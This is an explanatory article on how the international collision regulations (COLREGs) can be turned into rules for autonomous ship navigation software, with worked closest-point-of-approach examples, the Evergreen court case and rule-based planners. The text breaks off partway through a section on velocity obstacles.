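# Encoding the maritime collision regulations in autonomous ships that meet unfamiliar vessels

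## What do the collision regulations require when two ships meet?

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs) is the treaty that sets out how vessels must keep clear of one another. A conference in London agreed the text in October 1972, and it came into force on 15 July 1977. It binds every vessel, from yachts to tankers, on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can use. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has amended it seven times, but *A study on the development and trend of COLREGs* (Dong, Li and Tu, 2023) finds that the main framework has not substantially changed. The convention has 41 rules in six parts, according to IMO's *COLREG* page. Many of them concern lights, shapes and sound signals. Rules 4 to 19 govern steering, together with Rule 2 on responsibility.

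The collision regulations were written for people on a ship's bridge. They call for a lookout "by sight and hearing" and for "the ordinary practice of seamen", and they give only one exact figure for a meeting in open water, an angle of 22.5 degrees. Developers of autonomous ships have to turn this wording into conditions a computer can check.

Ships differ in how much of the steering the computer does. When IMO reviewed its treaties for autonomous ships, it used four degrees of autonomy, which the maritime news site gCaptain describes. At degree one, a crew sails the ship with automated decision support. At degree two, a remote operator controls the ship with seafarers on board. At degree three, a remote operator controls it with no crew on board, and at degree four, the ship's own systems decide. The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, uses "modes of operation" instead. In the text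 printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a function may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode may change during a voyage. A human master stays responsible throughout.

### One encounter in numbers

In this example, the ship making the decision, called the own ship, steers north at 10 m/s, a little over 19 knots. The other vessel is 3,000 m east and 3,000 m north of it and steers west at the same speed. Both run on engines and are in open water on a clear day, with no other traffic.

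Two quantities describe the danger. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Write r for the position of the other vessel as measured from the own ship, and v for the other vessel's velocity minus the own ship's velocity, each as an east part and a north part. Then

TCPA = −(r · v) / (v · v)

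CPA = | r + v × TCPA |

where the dot means: multiply the two east parts, multiply the two north parts, and add. Here r = (3000, 3000) and v = (−10, 0) − (0, 10) = (−10, −10). So r · v = −60,000 and v · v = 200, which gives a TCPA of 300 seconds. After 300 seconds r + v × TCPA is (0, 0), so the CPA is zero. The ships collide in five minutes. (A negative TCPA would mean that they had already passed their closest point.)

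If the own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard (right), its velocity becomes (5, 8.66) and v becomes (−15, −8.66). The TCPA drops to 237 seconds and the CPA rises to about 1,100 m. The own ship now passes behind the other vessel.

A 30-degree turn to port (left) produces exactly the same closest point of approach (CPA) as the turn to starboard, but it takes the own ship across the other vessel's bow. Geometry alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one turn to the other, but the rules do.

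The calculation is also a simplification. Dong and colleagues point out that it treats the ships as two moving points, with no length or turning circle. It holds only while the other vessel keeps its course and speed.

### Finding the other vessel

The formulas require the other vessel's position and velocity, and Rule 5 creates the duty to obtain them. Under this rule, every vessel must at all times keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means, so that it can fully judge the situation and the risk of collision. On an autonomous ship, the available means are mostly radar, cameras and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts each ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio.

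Software must infer a vessel's velocity from radar measurements of its position. Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, ran a small autonomous boat over 3.4 nautical miles of the Charles River in Boston, with a radar that rotates once every 2.5 seconds. Their software first discards false echoes from the dead zone close to the antenna, then any echo that overlaps land on the chart, and treats the rest as possible vessels. A Kalman filter tracks the centre of each one by predicting its next position and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. The filter assumes constant velocity, with some allowance for acceleration, so it is late to detect a turn by the other vessel.

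On conventional ships the delay can be longer. According to Dong and colleagues, an automatic radar plotting aid can show a new danger area only after the other ship has finished its manoeuvre and held steady for one to three minutes. That is a large part of the five minutes in the example.

AIS supplies course and speed directly. IMO requires it on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, on cargo ships of 500 and upwards on other voyages, and on passenger ships of any size. From 2028 a ship may carry a newer radio system, VDES, instead. Many yachts and small fishing boats fall below these thresholds and need not broadcast. The reports can also arrive late, contain noise and come too infrequently for crowded water, as Waltz and Okhrin note in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022). The required broadcast also doesn't include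 the manoeuvre a ship is about to make. Cameras can pick up the lights and shapes that show what kind of vessel it is and which way it is pointing.

Rule 7 governs what to conclude from all this. If there is any doubt whether a risk of collision exists, the vessel must act as if it does, and it must not make assumptions from scanty information, "especially scanty radar information". The rule also contains an old test that needs only a compass: risk exists if the bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change. In the example the other vessel stays exactly north-east of the own ship for the whole five minutes while the distance shrinks. Dong and colleagues give the formula that connects this test to the CPA. If d is the CPA, and D1 and D2 are the distances at two successive observations, the bearing changes by

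ΔB = arcsin(d / D2) − arcsin(d / D1)

If the closest point of approach is zero, the bearing does not change. After the 30-degree starboard turn, the distance falls from 4,243 m to 3,250 m in the first minute and the bearing shifts by about 4.7 degrees. Under Rule 7, risk of collision may remain despite a clear change of bearing, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow, or at close range. For example, one end of a long tow can be well clear while the other is not.

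Rule 6 requires a vessel always to go slowly enough to take effective action to avoid a collision and to stop within a suitable distance. The factors it lists include visibility, traffic density, the ship's own stopping distance and the chance that radar will miss small craft. A ship with weak sensors must therefore go slower, whatever closest point of approach it calculates.

### Which vessel keeps clear

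For vessels in sight of one another, Rules 13 to 15 distinguish three situations. In two of them, one ship must keep out of the other's way (the give-way vessel), and the other must at first keep its course and speed (the stand-on vessel).

Rule 13, which covers overtaking, comes first because it overrides the other rules in this group. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft the other's beam, the direction straight out to the side. At night, only the other's white sternlight is visible from that region. The overtaking vessel must give way, and a vessel in doubt must assume that it is overtaking. The duty lasts until the overtaking vessel is finally past and clear, even if the bearing later changes so that the meeting looks like a crossing. A program therefore has to store how the encounter began. Rule 13 does not specify which side to pass on, so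 Meyers and colleagues were stricter than the rule when they had their boat overtake on the right.

Rule 14 applies when two power-driven vessels meet head-on, or nearly so, with a risk of collision. Both must alter course to starboard, so that they pass port side to port side. Here too, a vessel that is unsure whether it is in this situation must assume that it is.

Rule 15 covers the remaining case, the crossing situation. When two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if the circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead. In the example, the other vessel lies 45 degrees off the own ship's starboard bow, so the own ship must keep clear. At night, its lookout would see the other vessel's red port light. Because the own ship should avoid crossing ahead, it should choose the starboard turn over the port turn with the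 same closest point of approach.

The kind of vessel can overturn this result. Rule 18 ranks vessels by how freely they can manoeuvre, and each must keep clear of those above it:

- vessels not under command, which some exceptional circumstance has left unable to manoeuvre, and vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre by their work, such as cable layers and dredgers (the rule does not rank these two against each other);
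- vessels fishing with gear that restricts their manoeuvring;
- sailing vessels, provided they are not using an engine;
- power-driven vessels.

All vessels except those in the top group should also avoid impeding a ship that its draught confines to deep water. If the own ship in the example were trawling, the other vessel would have to keep clear, even if every position and speed were the same. A planner therefore needs to know the other vessel's type as well as its track. The overtaking rule takes precedence over these distinctions, so a yacht under sail that overtakes a tanker must keep out of the tanker's way. Rules 9 and 10 add duties in narrow channels and in traffic separation schemes, the one-way lanes that IMO has adopted in busy waters.

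In fog, ships that cannot see each other are not divided into give-way and stand-on vessels. Rules 11 to 18, which make that division, apply only to vessels in sight of one another, and Rule 3 defines that as visual observation. Rule 19 applies instead and places the same duties on both ships. A ship that detects another by radar alone must judge whether a close-quarters situation is developing and, if so, take avoiding action in ample time. As far as possible, it must avoid turning to port for a vessel forward of its beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, and avoid turning towards a vessel abeam or behind the beam.

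### How to give way

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action, as far as possible, to keep well clear. Rule 8, which applies in any visibility, adds that the action must be positive and made in ample time. A change of course or speed must be large enough for another vessel to notice readily, by eye or by radar, and the vessel should avoid a series of small changes. The vessels must pass at a safe distance, and the vessel taking action must keep checking that its action is working until the other is finally past and clear.

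The example shows why both "early" and "substantial" matter. If the own ship turns 30 degrees at once, the CPA is 1,100 m. If it waits 150 seconds before making the same turn, the CPA is about 550 m. If it waits 240 seconds, the CPA is only 220 m, less than the length of the 320-metre tanker that Waltz and Okhrin simulate. A 5-degree turn made at once gives a CPA of about 185 m and would be hard to tell from noise on the other vessel's radar.

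A vessel can also change speed instead of turning. Under Rule 8 it must slow down or stop if necessary to avoid collision or to gain time to assess the situation. If the own ship could drop from 10 to 5 m/s at once, the CPA would be about 1,340 m, which is better than the turn achieves. However, large ships lose speed slowly, and other vessels find a change of speed harder to see than a turn. Under Rule 8, a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough sea room and the turn does not create a close-quarters situation with another vessel. None of these rules gives a number for "safe", "early" or "substantial", and mariners and courts have argued over such words for decades.

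### What the stand-on vessel does

The stand-on vessel has the harder rule to program, because its duty changes during the encounter. Rule 17 has three stages.

When one vessel has to keep out of the way, the other must keep its course and speed. In the example, this duty falls to the westbound vessel. The own ship's calculation of the closest point of approach (CPA) is valid because the westbound vessel keeps its course and speed.

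Once it "becomes apparent" that the give-way vessel is failing to act as the rules require, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre on its own to avoid collision. This permission was new in 1972. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told American mariners that the revised rules would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than before.

Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best help avoid it. That point depends on how quickly the give-way vessel can turn or stop, which the stand-on vessel can only estimate.

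Through all three stages the give-way vessel keeps its own duty. It cannot count on the other to solve the problem.

In a crossing situation, a power-driven vessel that acts at the may-act stage must, if the circumstances allow, "not alter course to port for a vessel on her own port side". Suppose the own ship has held its course and speed for 150 seconds and the westbound vessel decides to act. A 30-degree turn to port would take the westbound vessel behind the own ship with a CPA of about 550 m. A 30-degree turn to starboard would give the same CPA, so the two turns are equally good by that measure.

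But the own ship may at the same moment make the 30-degree starboard turn that was already required. If the other vessel has turned to starboard, the two turns add up and the CPA is about 1,060 m. If it has turned to port, the turns cancel exactly, so the CPA is zero again and the collision comes in 110 seconds instead of 150. The ban on turning to port protects against this late correction. As reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, the rules apply the ban only at the may-act stage. At the must-act stage, the stand-on vessel must take whatever action will best aid to avoid collision.

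### Good seamanship and departures from the rules

Rule 2 qualifies all the other rules, and its two parts have opposing effects. Rule 2(a) adds to the duties. Obeying the other rules does not excuse an owner, master or crew who neglect a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen, or the special circumstances of the case, may require. A ship could therefore comply literally with Rules 5 to 18 and still be at fault. The regulations do not list these precautions, so a programmer cannot copy them into code.

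Rule 2(b) allows a ship to depart from the rules when this is "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Whoever applies the rules must consider every danger and any special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved. A shorter route or a fuel saving never justifies a departure.

Suppose the 30-degree turn would run the own ship aground on a shoal close to starboard. The shoal is a special circumstance, but with five minutes left it does not yet justify crossing the other vessel's bow. The own ship can slow down, which Rule 8 allows, and so increase the CPA without departing from the rules. If it waits until a minute before the collision, slowing may no longer be enough, and turning to port may be the only way to avoid the other vessel. Rule 2(b) would then permit the turn, but the ship would still be at fault under Rules 8 and 16 for the delay.

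## Why can two ships that both follow the rules misread each other?

The collision regulations prescribe a manoeuvre for each ship, but whether that manoeuvre is safe depends on what the other ship does at the same time. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Two people who meet in a corridor pass easily if both step to their right or both to their left, but they bump if one steps right and the other left. They can then stop and try again, which a loaded tanker cannot do.

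### Nine combinations of choices

In the worked encounter, the own ship steers north, the other vessel steers west, and they will collide in 300 seconds. The own ship must give way and turns 30 degrees to starboard at once. Suppose the officer on the other vessel has grown nervous and, at the same moment, turns 30 degrees to port to pass behind the own ship. The own ship's velocity is now (5, 8.66) and the other vessel's is (−8.66, −5), so the relative velocity v is (−13.66, −13.66). It still points along the line between the ships, so the CPA is again zero, and they collide after 220 seconds instead of 300.

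The table gives the CPA for every combination of three choices, if both ships act at once and every turn is 30 degrees.

| | Other vessel holds its course | Other vessel turns to starboard | Other vessel turns to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ship holds its course | 0 | 1,100 m | 1,100 m |
| Own ship turns to starboard | 1,100 m | 2,120 m | 0 |
| Own ship turns to port | 1,100 m | 0 | 2,120 m |

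The zeros come from a symmetry. At the start, the ships' tracks are mirror images of each other across a line halfway between the ships, at right angles to the line that joins them. Mirror-image tracks meet on that halfway line. A mirror swaps port and starboard, so two starboard turns break the symmetry, but a starboard turn and an equal port turn keep it, and the ships still collide.

Each ship can turn to port, turn to starboard or hold its course, and six of the nine combinations are safe. Suppose each officer wants to pass at 1,000 m or more and would rather stay on course. Then the four combinations in which one ship turns, either way, and the other holds its course are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither officer gains by changing only their own choice. The collision regulations prescribe the one in which the own ship turns to starboard and the other vessel holds its course. An officer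 can rely on that choice only if they trust the officer on the other ship to know it too.

Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, brought this way of thinking to the *Journal of Navigation*. Cannell complained that writers on the rules set personal experience against very general mathematics, with no accepted criteria for judging either, and wanted to start by defining formally what a successful rule of the road must achieve. The paper cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who cannot communicate settle on the same choice, and the philosopher David Lewis, who explained conventions as habits that people keep because they expect others to keep them. It also cites work on "hypergames", in which the players have different ideas of what game they are playing. Hypergames fit ships particularly well, as the overtaking boundary below will show.

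Officers don't always do what the rules prescribe. *Behaviour Patterns in Crossing Situations* (Kemp, 2009) reports radar simulator trials from some thirty years earlier. Each subject met one vessel on a course at right angles to their own, with a collision due in 33 minutes. When the vessel came from the starboard bow, 23 of 24 experienced mariners turned to starboard, and the last one changed speed. When it came from the port bow, which is the other vessel's situation in the worked encounter, 8 mariners turned to starboard, 9 turned to port and 6 changed speed. Among 15 people who had never been to sea, 10 turned to port, so Kemp regards that as the natural manoeuvre. Instinct therefore matches the rules on the give-way ship but conflicts with them on the stand-on ship.

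If officers from Kemp's two groups met and acted at the same moment, one ship would turn to starboard and the other to port in three of every eight encounters. The true figure is surely lower, because officers watch each other and seldom act at the same moment. Some of the mariners may also have thought that no rule applied yet, since they had 33 minutes left. Dong and colleagues report that crews have no accepted criterion for when the rules begin to apply.

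The more experienced mariners were less likely to follow the rules. Of the seven with under ten years at sea, one chose to turn to port or speed up, compared with eleven of the sixteen with more experience. Kemp argues that a risky manoeuvre ends the encounter quickly and relieves anxiety, so each success strengthens the habit.

Kemp returned to these old results because John Wilde Crosbie had proposed replacing the steering rules with a single nineteenth-century rule that a ship taking action must not pass ahead of the other. The rule is simple, and half of Kemp's mariners were already following it. In the worked encounter, however, it sends the own ship to starboard and the other vessel to port, and the CPA is zero. Crosbie thought such clashes would be rare and easy to resolve. Two officers might well resolve one by eye, but two computers running the same code could keep making mirror-image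 corrections until very late, because the rule treats port and starboard alike.

The present rules don't remove the problem entirely either, because Rule 17's ban on port turns still lets the stand-on vessel slow down. If the other vessel halves its speed just as the own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard, the two come within about 300 m of each other, whereas either action alone would have kept them more than 1,000 m apart. The own ship is trying to pass behind the other vessel, which stays in its way by slowing down.

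### The words that the rules leave open

A convention works only if both parties read it the same way, and much of the wording in the collision regulations can be read in different ways. Wróbel, Gil and colleagues (2022), in *The Vagueness of COLREG versus Collision Avoidance Techniques*, list "safe speed", "scanty information", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" among the expressions that a program cannot use as they stand. The rules also use "early and substantial" in Rule 16, "good seamanship" in Rule 8, and "becomes apparent" in Rule 17, for the moment when it is clear that the give-way vessel is not doing its duty. Aviation has exact separation values, but the right distance at sea depends on the size and handling of the ships, the room available, the weather and the traffic, and the drafters left it to the officer.

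Engineers therefore have to choose numbers, and they often do so without comment. Wróbel and colleagues examined 79 papers, published up to the end of 2021, that presented collision-avoidance methods as compliant with the rules. No paper covered all the regulations, and many left out Rules 2, 6, 18 and 19, but 99 per cent dealt with Rule 14 on head-on meetings. Although that rule depends on the phrase "nearly reciprocal" courses, 82 per cent never discussed what it means. Some simply classed a meeting as head-on if the other vessel lay within 5 degrees of the bow. The reviewers counted a paper as ignoring an ambiguity even if it supplied a workable number, so the 82 per cent can include papers that did so. Leaving the choice unexplained still matters, because the designers of another ship cannot know what it was.

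*Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) turns figures from earlier literature and discussions with experts into possible amendments.

| What the rule leaves open | Figure proposed |
|---|---|
| Rule 2(b): when a ship may depart from the rules | CPA of 0.5 nm and TCPA of 6 minutes |
| Rule 7: when risk of collision exists | CPA of 0.5 nm and TCPA of 6 minutes |
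| Rule 8: a change of course that others will notice | at least 15 degrees |
| Rule 8: a safe passing distance | at least 0.5 nm |
| Rule 16: "early" action by the give-way vessel | at 2 nm in open water, 1 nm in restricted water |
| Rule 17: when the stand-on vessel acts | CPA of 0.5 nm and TCPA of 6 minutes |

The 15 degrees comes from a published sea trial, and the 1 and 2 nm come from a general guideline of the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Each figure looks reasonable alone, but together they conflict. In the worked encounter, the ships close at 14.1 m/s. The amended Rule 17 would oblige the stand-on vessel to act six minutes before the collision, when the ships are 2.75 nm apart. The amended Rule 16 would oblige the give-way vessel to act at 2 nm, 98 seconds later. The ship with the right to hold its course would therefore have to move first. This happens whenever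 two ships on a collision course close at more than about 20 knots, because one threshold is a time and the other a distance. Hannaford and colleagues wrote the figures as survey questions, kept uniform for consistency, and were not proposing them as finished law. But an engineer who picks thresholds one rule at a time can easily make the same mistake.

Two ships can also clash when each uses a reasonable but different minimum passing distance. Suppose the own ship makes its 30-degree turn at once and will pass at 1,100 m (0.59 nm), which satisfies the half-mile standard. An officer on the other vessel who regards a full mile as the minimum will judge the give-way vessel's action insufficient, and Rule 17 then permits the officer to act. If the officer halves their vessel's speed one minute after the own ship's turn, the ships pass at about 500 m, less than half the distance they would otherwise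 have had, even though both crews followed the rules as they understood them.

Rule 8(f) can give a vessel two conflicting duties. A vessel that must "not impede" another has to leave it enough room, even after risk of collision has arisen. By then the ordinary rules may have made the same vessel the stand-on vessel, which has to keep its course and speed. Dong and colleagues report that seafarers call this provision the "Confusion Clause".

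### One degree between overtaking and crossing

The rules give one exact figure for open water. The overtaking line lies 22.5 degrees abaft the beam of the ship ahead, which is 112.5 degrees from that ship's bow.

The line between overtaking and crossing hardly matters on the port side of the ship ahead. A vessel approaching from that side has the ship to its own starboard, so it must give way in either case. On the starboard side, the line determines which vessel must give way. An overtaking vessel must keep clear, but in a crossing the ship ahead must keep clear because it has the other vessel to starboard.

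Suppose the own ship is steering north at 6 m/s. Another vessel, 1,800 m away and exactly 112.5 degrees to starboard of the own ship's bow, is steering 326 degrees at 10 m/s. The bearing stays constant, and on these courses the ships will collide in five minutes. The own ship's instruments put the angle at 113 degrees, so its software classes the other vessel as overtaking and holds course. The other vessel's instruments put the angle at 112 degrees, so its software classes the encounter as a crossing with the own ship to port, and also holds course. Each ship is now waiting for the other to give way. This is a hypergame, as the term is used in the work Cannell cites.

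An error of one degree is easy to make. The angle depends on the own ship's heading, which it reads from a compass but the other vessel has to estimate. A radar track shows the other ship's course over the ground, and for a ship moving at 6 m/s, a cross-current of a fifth of a knot is enough to make that course differ from its heading by one degree. At night the lights cannot rule out such an error, because Annex I of the regulations allows a sternlight or sidelight to remain visible for up to 5 degrees beyond this edge of its sector.

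Rule 13 requires a vessel in doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is. This would solve the problem if the other vessel's software accounted for uncertainty, but a program that only compares 112 with 112.5 degrees returns "crossing". The engineer has to add a margin for doubt, for example by having the approaching vessel treat every angle above 107.5 degrees as overtaking. In the example, the other vessel then gives way, the own ship holds its course, and the two readings agree.

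The margin of doubt can itself cause a misreading, even when both ships measure correctly. Suppose the true angle is 110 degrees, with the same speeds and distance and the ships again on a collision course. The own ship finds a crossing and gives way by slowing from 6 to 3 m/s, which would let the other vessel pass ahead at 650 m. The other vessel is inside its margin of doubt, so it assumes that it is overtaking and turns 15 degrees to port, which would take it behind the own ship at 540 m. Together the two actions bring the ships within about 100 m of each other. Rule 13 gives no guidance to a ship that is unsure whether another vessel is overtaking it, so the own ship gets no warning that the other vessel may read the encounter differently.

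The instruction for cases of doubt prevents the worst outcome, in which both ships hold their course and speed, as long as the margin is larger than the measurement errors. There is still a band of angles in which both ships manoeuvre, and the remedy there is to choose a manoeuvre that works under either reading. If the other vessel turns 15 degrees to starboard, it passes at about 720 m when the own ship does nothing and at almost 1,200 m when the own ship slows. Rule 17 would also allow the other vessel to turn to starboard as the stand-on vessel in a crossing.

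The boundary between head-on and crossing meetings causes less trouble. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, each 6 degrees off the other's bow, and one program uses a 5-degree limit for head-on meetings while the other uses 10 degrees. The first classifies the meeting as a crossing and the second as head-on. Both ships in a head-on meeting turn to starboard, and the give-way vessel in a crossing normally does too, so at least one ship turns to starboard and neither turns to port. Trouble arises when the ships would have passed clear without turning. Suppose they are on opposite courses and due to pass starboard to starboard at 400 m. If one of them classifies the meeting as head-on from 6,000 m away and turns only 5 degrees to starboard, they will pass about 140 m apart. A 30-degree turn would increase that distance to more than 1,100 m.

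### The Evergreen case

Courts also disagree about which rule applies, even when they have years to decide. On the clear night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates when it collided with the *Alexandra 1*, an incoming very large crude oil carrier, just outside the port's dredged channel. The UK Supreme Court (2021) puts the damage at over $9.3 million to the tanker and over $2.5 million to the container ship.

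The owners of the *Ever Smart* argued that the ships had been crossing and that the *Alexandra 1* should have given way. The Admiralty Court in London held that the crossing rules did not apply and put 80 per cent of the liability on the *Ever Smart*. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision, but the UK Supreme Court overturned both rulings in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021).

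One of the two questions in the appeal was whether Rule 9, the narrow channel rule, displaces the crossing rules when an outbound ship meets one heading for the channel entrance. According to *Jebel Ali Collision Prompts Focus on Crossing Rules* (2021), a report by the Maritime Law Association of Australia and New Zealand, the judges held that courts should set the crossing rules aside only where absolutely necessary. A ship that is on its way to the entrance or waiting there is still subject to the crossing rules, and the narrow channel rule does not determine its course until it is shaping its course to enter.

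The Supreme Court also held that the give-way vessel need not be on a steady course for the crossing rules to apply. If two ships approach each other on a steady bearing, they are crossing with a risk of collision, even if the give-way vessel's course is erratic.

That second answer matters for software because a program that waits for a stable track before it assigns duties would begin later than the law requires. When a tanker wanders at low speed, its computed CPA changes every few seconds, but its bearing, which Rule 7 already names as a test, can stay steady. An engineer can act on the ruling by having the program check the trend of the bearing alongside the CPA.

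The ruling has force only in English law, but Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects it to become the leading authority on the regulations and to have influence well beyond England. Appeals on this subject are rare, so designers can't count on the courts to clear up the remaining open terms. Simon Rainey, counsel for the winning side, told Lloyd's List (2021) that the ruling was the first such judgment in over 40 years.

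### Writing the case law into software

In 2025 a group at the universities of Surrey and Bath tried to give a computer the reasoning that courts use. Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, start from the observation that the regulations contain many duties and no general order among them. Lawyers supply one from the wording, from past judgments and from maxims, such as the maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one. Verma and colleagues turned this into a sequence of nine steps that the program runs through from the top:

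1. immediate danger, which permits departure under Rule 2(b);
2. the special status of a vessel, such as one engaged in fishing;
3. restricted visibility;
4. narrow channels and traffic lanes;
5. the type of encounter (overtaking, head-on or crossing);
6. conflicts between the earlier steps, which the program settles by precedent;
7. a check that the chosen action leaves enough distance;
8. sound and light signals;
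9. a log of the rules used.

Each step consists of short logical statements, for example that a vessel in a certain range of bearings is in the overtaking arc. The program can print the chain of statements that led to a manoeuvre. The same statements serve as background knowledge for inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning in which a program searches for readable rules that explain labelled examples. People supply the legal structure and the examples, and the program proposes refinements that people can read and correct. Verma and colleagues leave the learning stage to a companion paper and work through three scenarios by hand, including a crossing in a narrow channel. They report that the results match expert decisions. Three scenarios they chose themselves are a weak test, and none involved a second ship with different software.

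Verma and colleagues' nine steps put the narrow channel rule above the crossing rules, but in the Evergreen case the Supreme Court gave the crossing rules priority except where necessity requires otherwise. The program therefore needs an exception that keeps Rule 15 in force until the ship's "final approach" to the channel. Without that exception, the nine steps would reproduce the view that the Court rejected.

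Small choices in how bearings are coded can lead two ships to misread each other. Verma and colleagues divide the horizon into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees, numbered from dead ahead, and define the overtaking arc as sectors 10 to 22. Sector 10 corresponds to 112.5 degrees, but if each sector is centred on its compass point, as the numbering suggests, it begins at about 107 degrees. This margin of doubt is useful for a ship coming up from behind but dangerous for the ship ahead. At a true angle of 109 degrees, the ship ahead would class the other vessel as overtaking and keep its course and speed. The other vessel, if it used the exact 112.5-degree line, would find a crossing and do the same. This could happen without any measurement error, so only a ship that may be overtaking should use the margin.

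A log of the reasoning will help a court or an accident investigator afterwards. The officer on the other ship sees only the manoeuvre.

### Should the rules change?

Most officers surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues want to keep the rules' wording vague. Between January and March 2021, 223 licensed deck officers completed the survey. For each rule, they compared the present text with an amended version and chose the one they thought would better preserve safety once crewless ships were at sea. For each figure in the table above, between 80 and 93 per cent preferred the present text. They objected most to the 15-degree minimum for a change of course. Many wrote that a fixed number would be dangerous, since half a mile is not the same margin for a yacht as for a loaded tanker.

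The officers did support some changes. Seventy-two per cent favoured a rule that autonomous ships carry a special light, and just over half wanted separate traffic lanes for them. The light would help an officer recognise a ship whose decisions may be unfamiliar, and the lanes would help the officer avoid it.

The survey has weaknesses as evidence for or against specific numbers. Hannaford and colleagues recruited officers through professional networks and personal contacts, and each question offered only one figure. They also didn't ask about settings inside one ship's computer, where an officer might accept 15 degrees despite rejecting it as a legal minimum for every vessel.

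Another argument for leaving the rules alone is that amendments can create new doubts. Cooper (2001), in *Removal of an Ambiguity from the Maritime Collision Regulations*, warned that a then-recent amendment had introduced "a serious, dangerous doubt". Some experts cited by Hannaford and colleagues think that better teaching of the rules would prevent more collisions than new wording would. The first autonomous ships will also sail among crewed ships, whose officers learned the current rules.

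Wróbel and colleagues hold that a computer needs exact and unambiguous commands. They add that crewed ships still collide, so people evidently have trouble with the wording too. The complaint is older than autonomous ships. Stitt (2002), writing as a mariner in *The COLREGS*, objected to verbosity, duplication and "weasel words", and proposed a rewrite. Dong and colleagues would go further and rebuild the steering rules, because the present division between ships in sight of one another and ships in fog assumes a human lookout. They concede that a rewrite would leave old and new practice in conflict for a long time, but say that small patches would leave the underlying faults in place. They also describe the sociologist Belcher's argument that no set of rules can cover every situation, and that deleting unenforceable provisions would do more good than adding interpretations.

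The overtaking line shows that exact numbers reduce disagreement but don't remove it. The rules define the line with an exact figure, but two ships can still disagree because each takes its own measurements. A shared number limits that disagreement to measurement error, which may be a degree or two. Private numbers allow a far larger gap, such as the one between the half mile and the full mile in the example above. For coordination, it matters more that both ships use the same figure than that the figure is the best possible one.

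According to Hannaford and colleagues, IMO reviewed the regulations for autonomous ships and concluded that ships without crews would require some amendments, but that the text should keep as much of its present content as possible. It also recognised official interpretations as an alternative to amendment, except for fully autonomous ships. As a middle course, IMO could publish the thresholds that autonomous ships must use and let officers on crewed ships keep the judgement they want to protect. An officer who met an autonomous ship would then know at what distance it would act and how far it would turn. The thresholds would have to stay close to ordinary practice, since Wróbel and colleagues insist that autonomous ships must not behave in ways that human seafarers cannot understand.

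## How does a planner without machine learning turn the rules into a manoeuvre?

A planner without machine learning calculates a course and speed in explicit steps that an engineer can read. It repeats the same cycle with new measurements each time. The values that the rules leave unspecified, such as a safe distance, are constants in its code.

### One control cycle

The cycle begins with tracking. For each new radar picture, the software on the boat that Meyers and colleagues ran on the Charles River matches each echo to a vessel. It accepts a match only within 25 m, the farthest a vessel at 10 m/s can travel between two pictures. If a vessel's echo briefly merges with the shore, the software keeps tracking the vessel using its own prediction.

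The planner then tests for risk of collision. *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles* (2011), by Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, sets one limit for the TCPA and another for the CPA. The software looks for a rule to apply only when both values fall below their limits.

The planner then classifies the encounter as overtaking, head-on, crossing from the right or crossing from the left, by comparing the headings, the bearing and the sideways distance. Positions alone are not enough, because two boats in the same arrangement may or may not be crossing with a risk of collision, depending on their speeds. The Charles River boat uses a simpler test, the difference between the two headings, and applies it only to vessels ahead.

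Noisy measurements can make the classification change repeatedly, which would make the boat swerve back and forth. Kuwata and colleagues therefore keep a rule active until the other vessel has failed the test several times in a row. This also makes the manoeuvre easier for people on other boats to understand. A few cycles of memory are not enough for Rule 13, which binds an overtaking vessel until it is past and clear. In *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020), Bergman and Ljungqvist store the encounter type as part of the ship's state, so the planner carries it along each path it considers. They have tested this only in simulation.

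The last step is to choose a manoeuvre. Kuwata and colleagues' software considers a grid of 4,096 combinations of speed and course, removes those that lead to a collision or break a rule, and scores the rest. A combination scores better if it gives a longer time to collision and is closer to the velocity the boat would otherwise take. The calculation takes about a millisecond, and the boat repeats it every second. Meyers and colleagues instead mark a forbidden area on the chart, on the side of the other vessel where the rule forbids passing, and have the computer find a short path around it.

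### Velocity obstacles

A velocity obstacle is the set of own-ship velocities that lead to a collision if the other vessel keeps its velocity. "Collision" usually means coming closer than some minimum distance. Suppose the designer sets this distance to 1,000 m for the worked encounter, in which the other vessel starts 4,243 m to the north-east.

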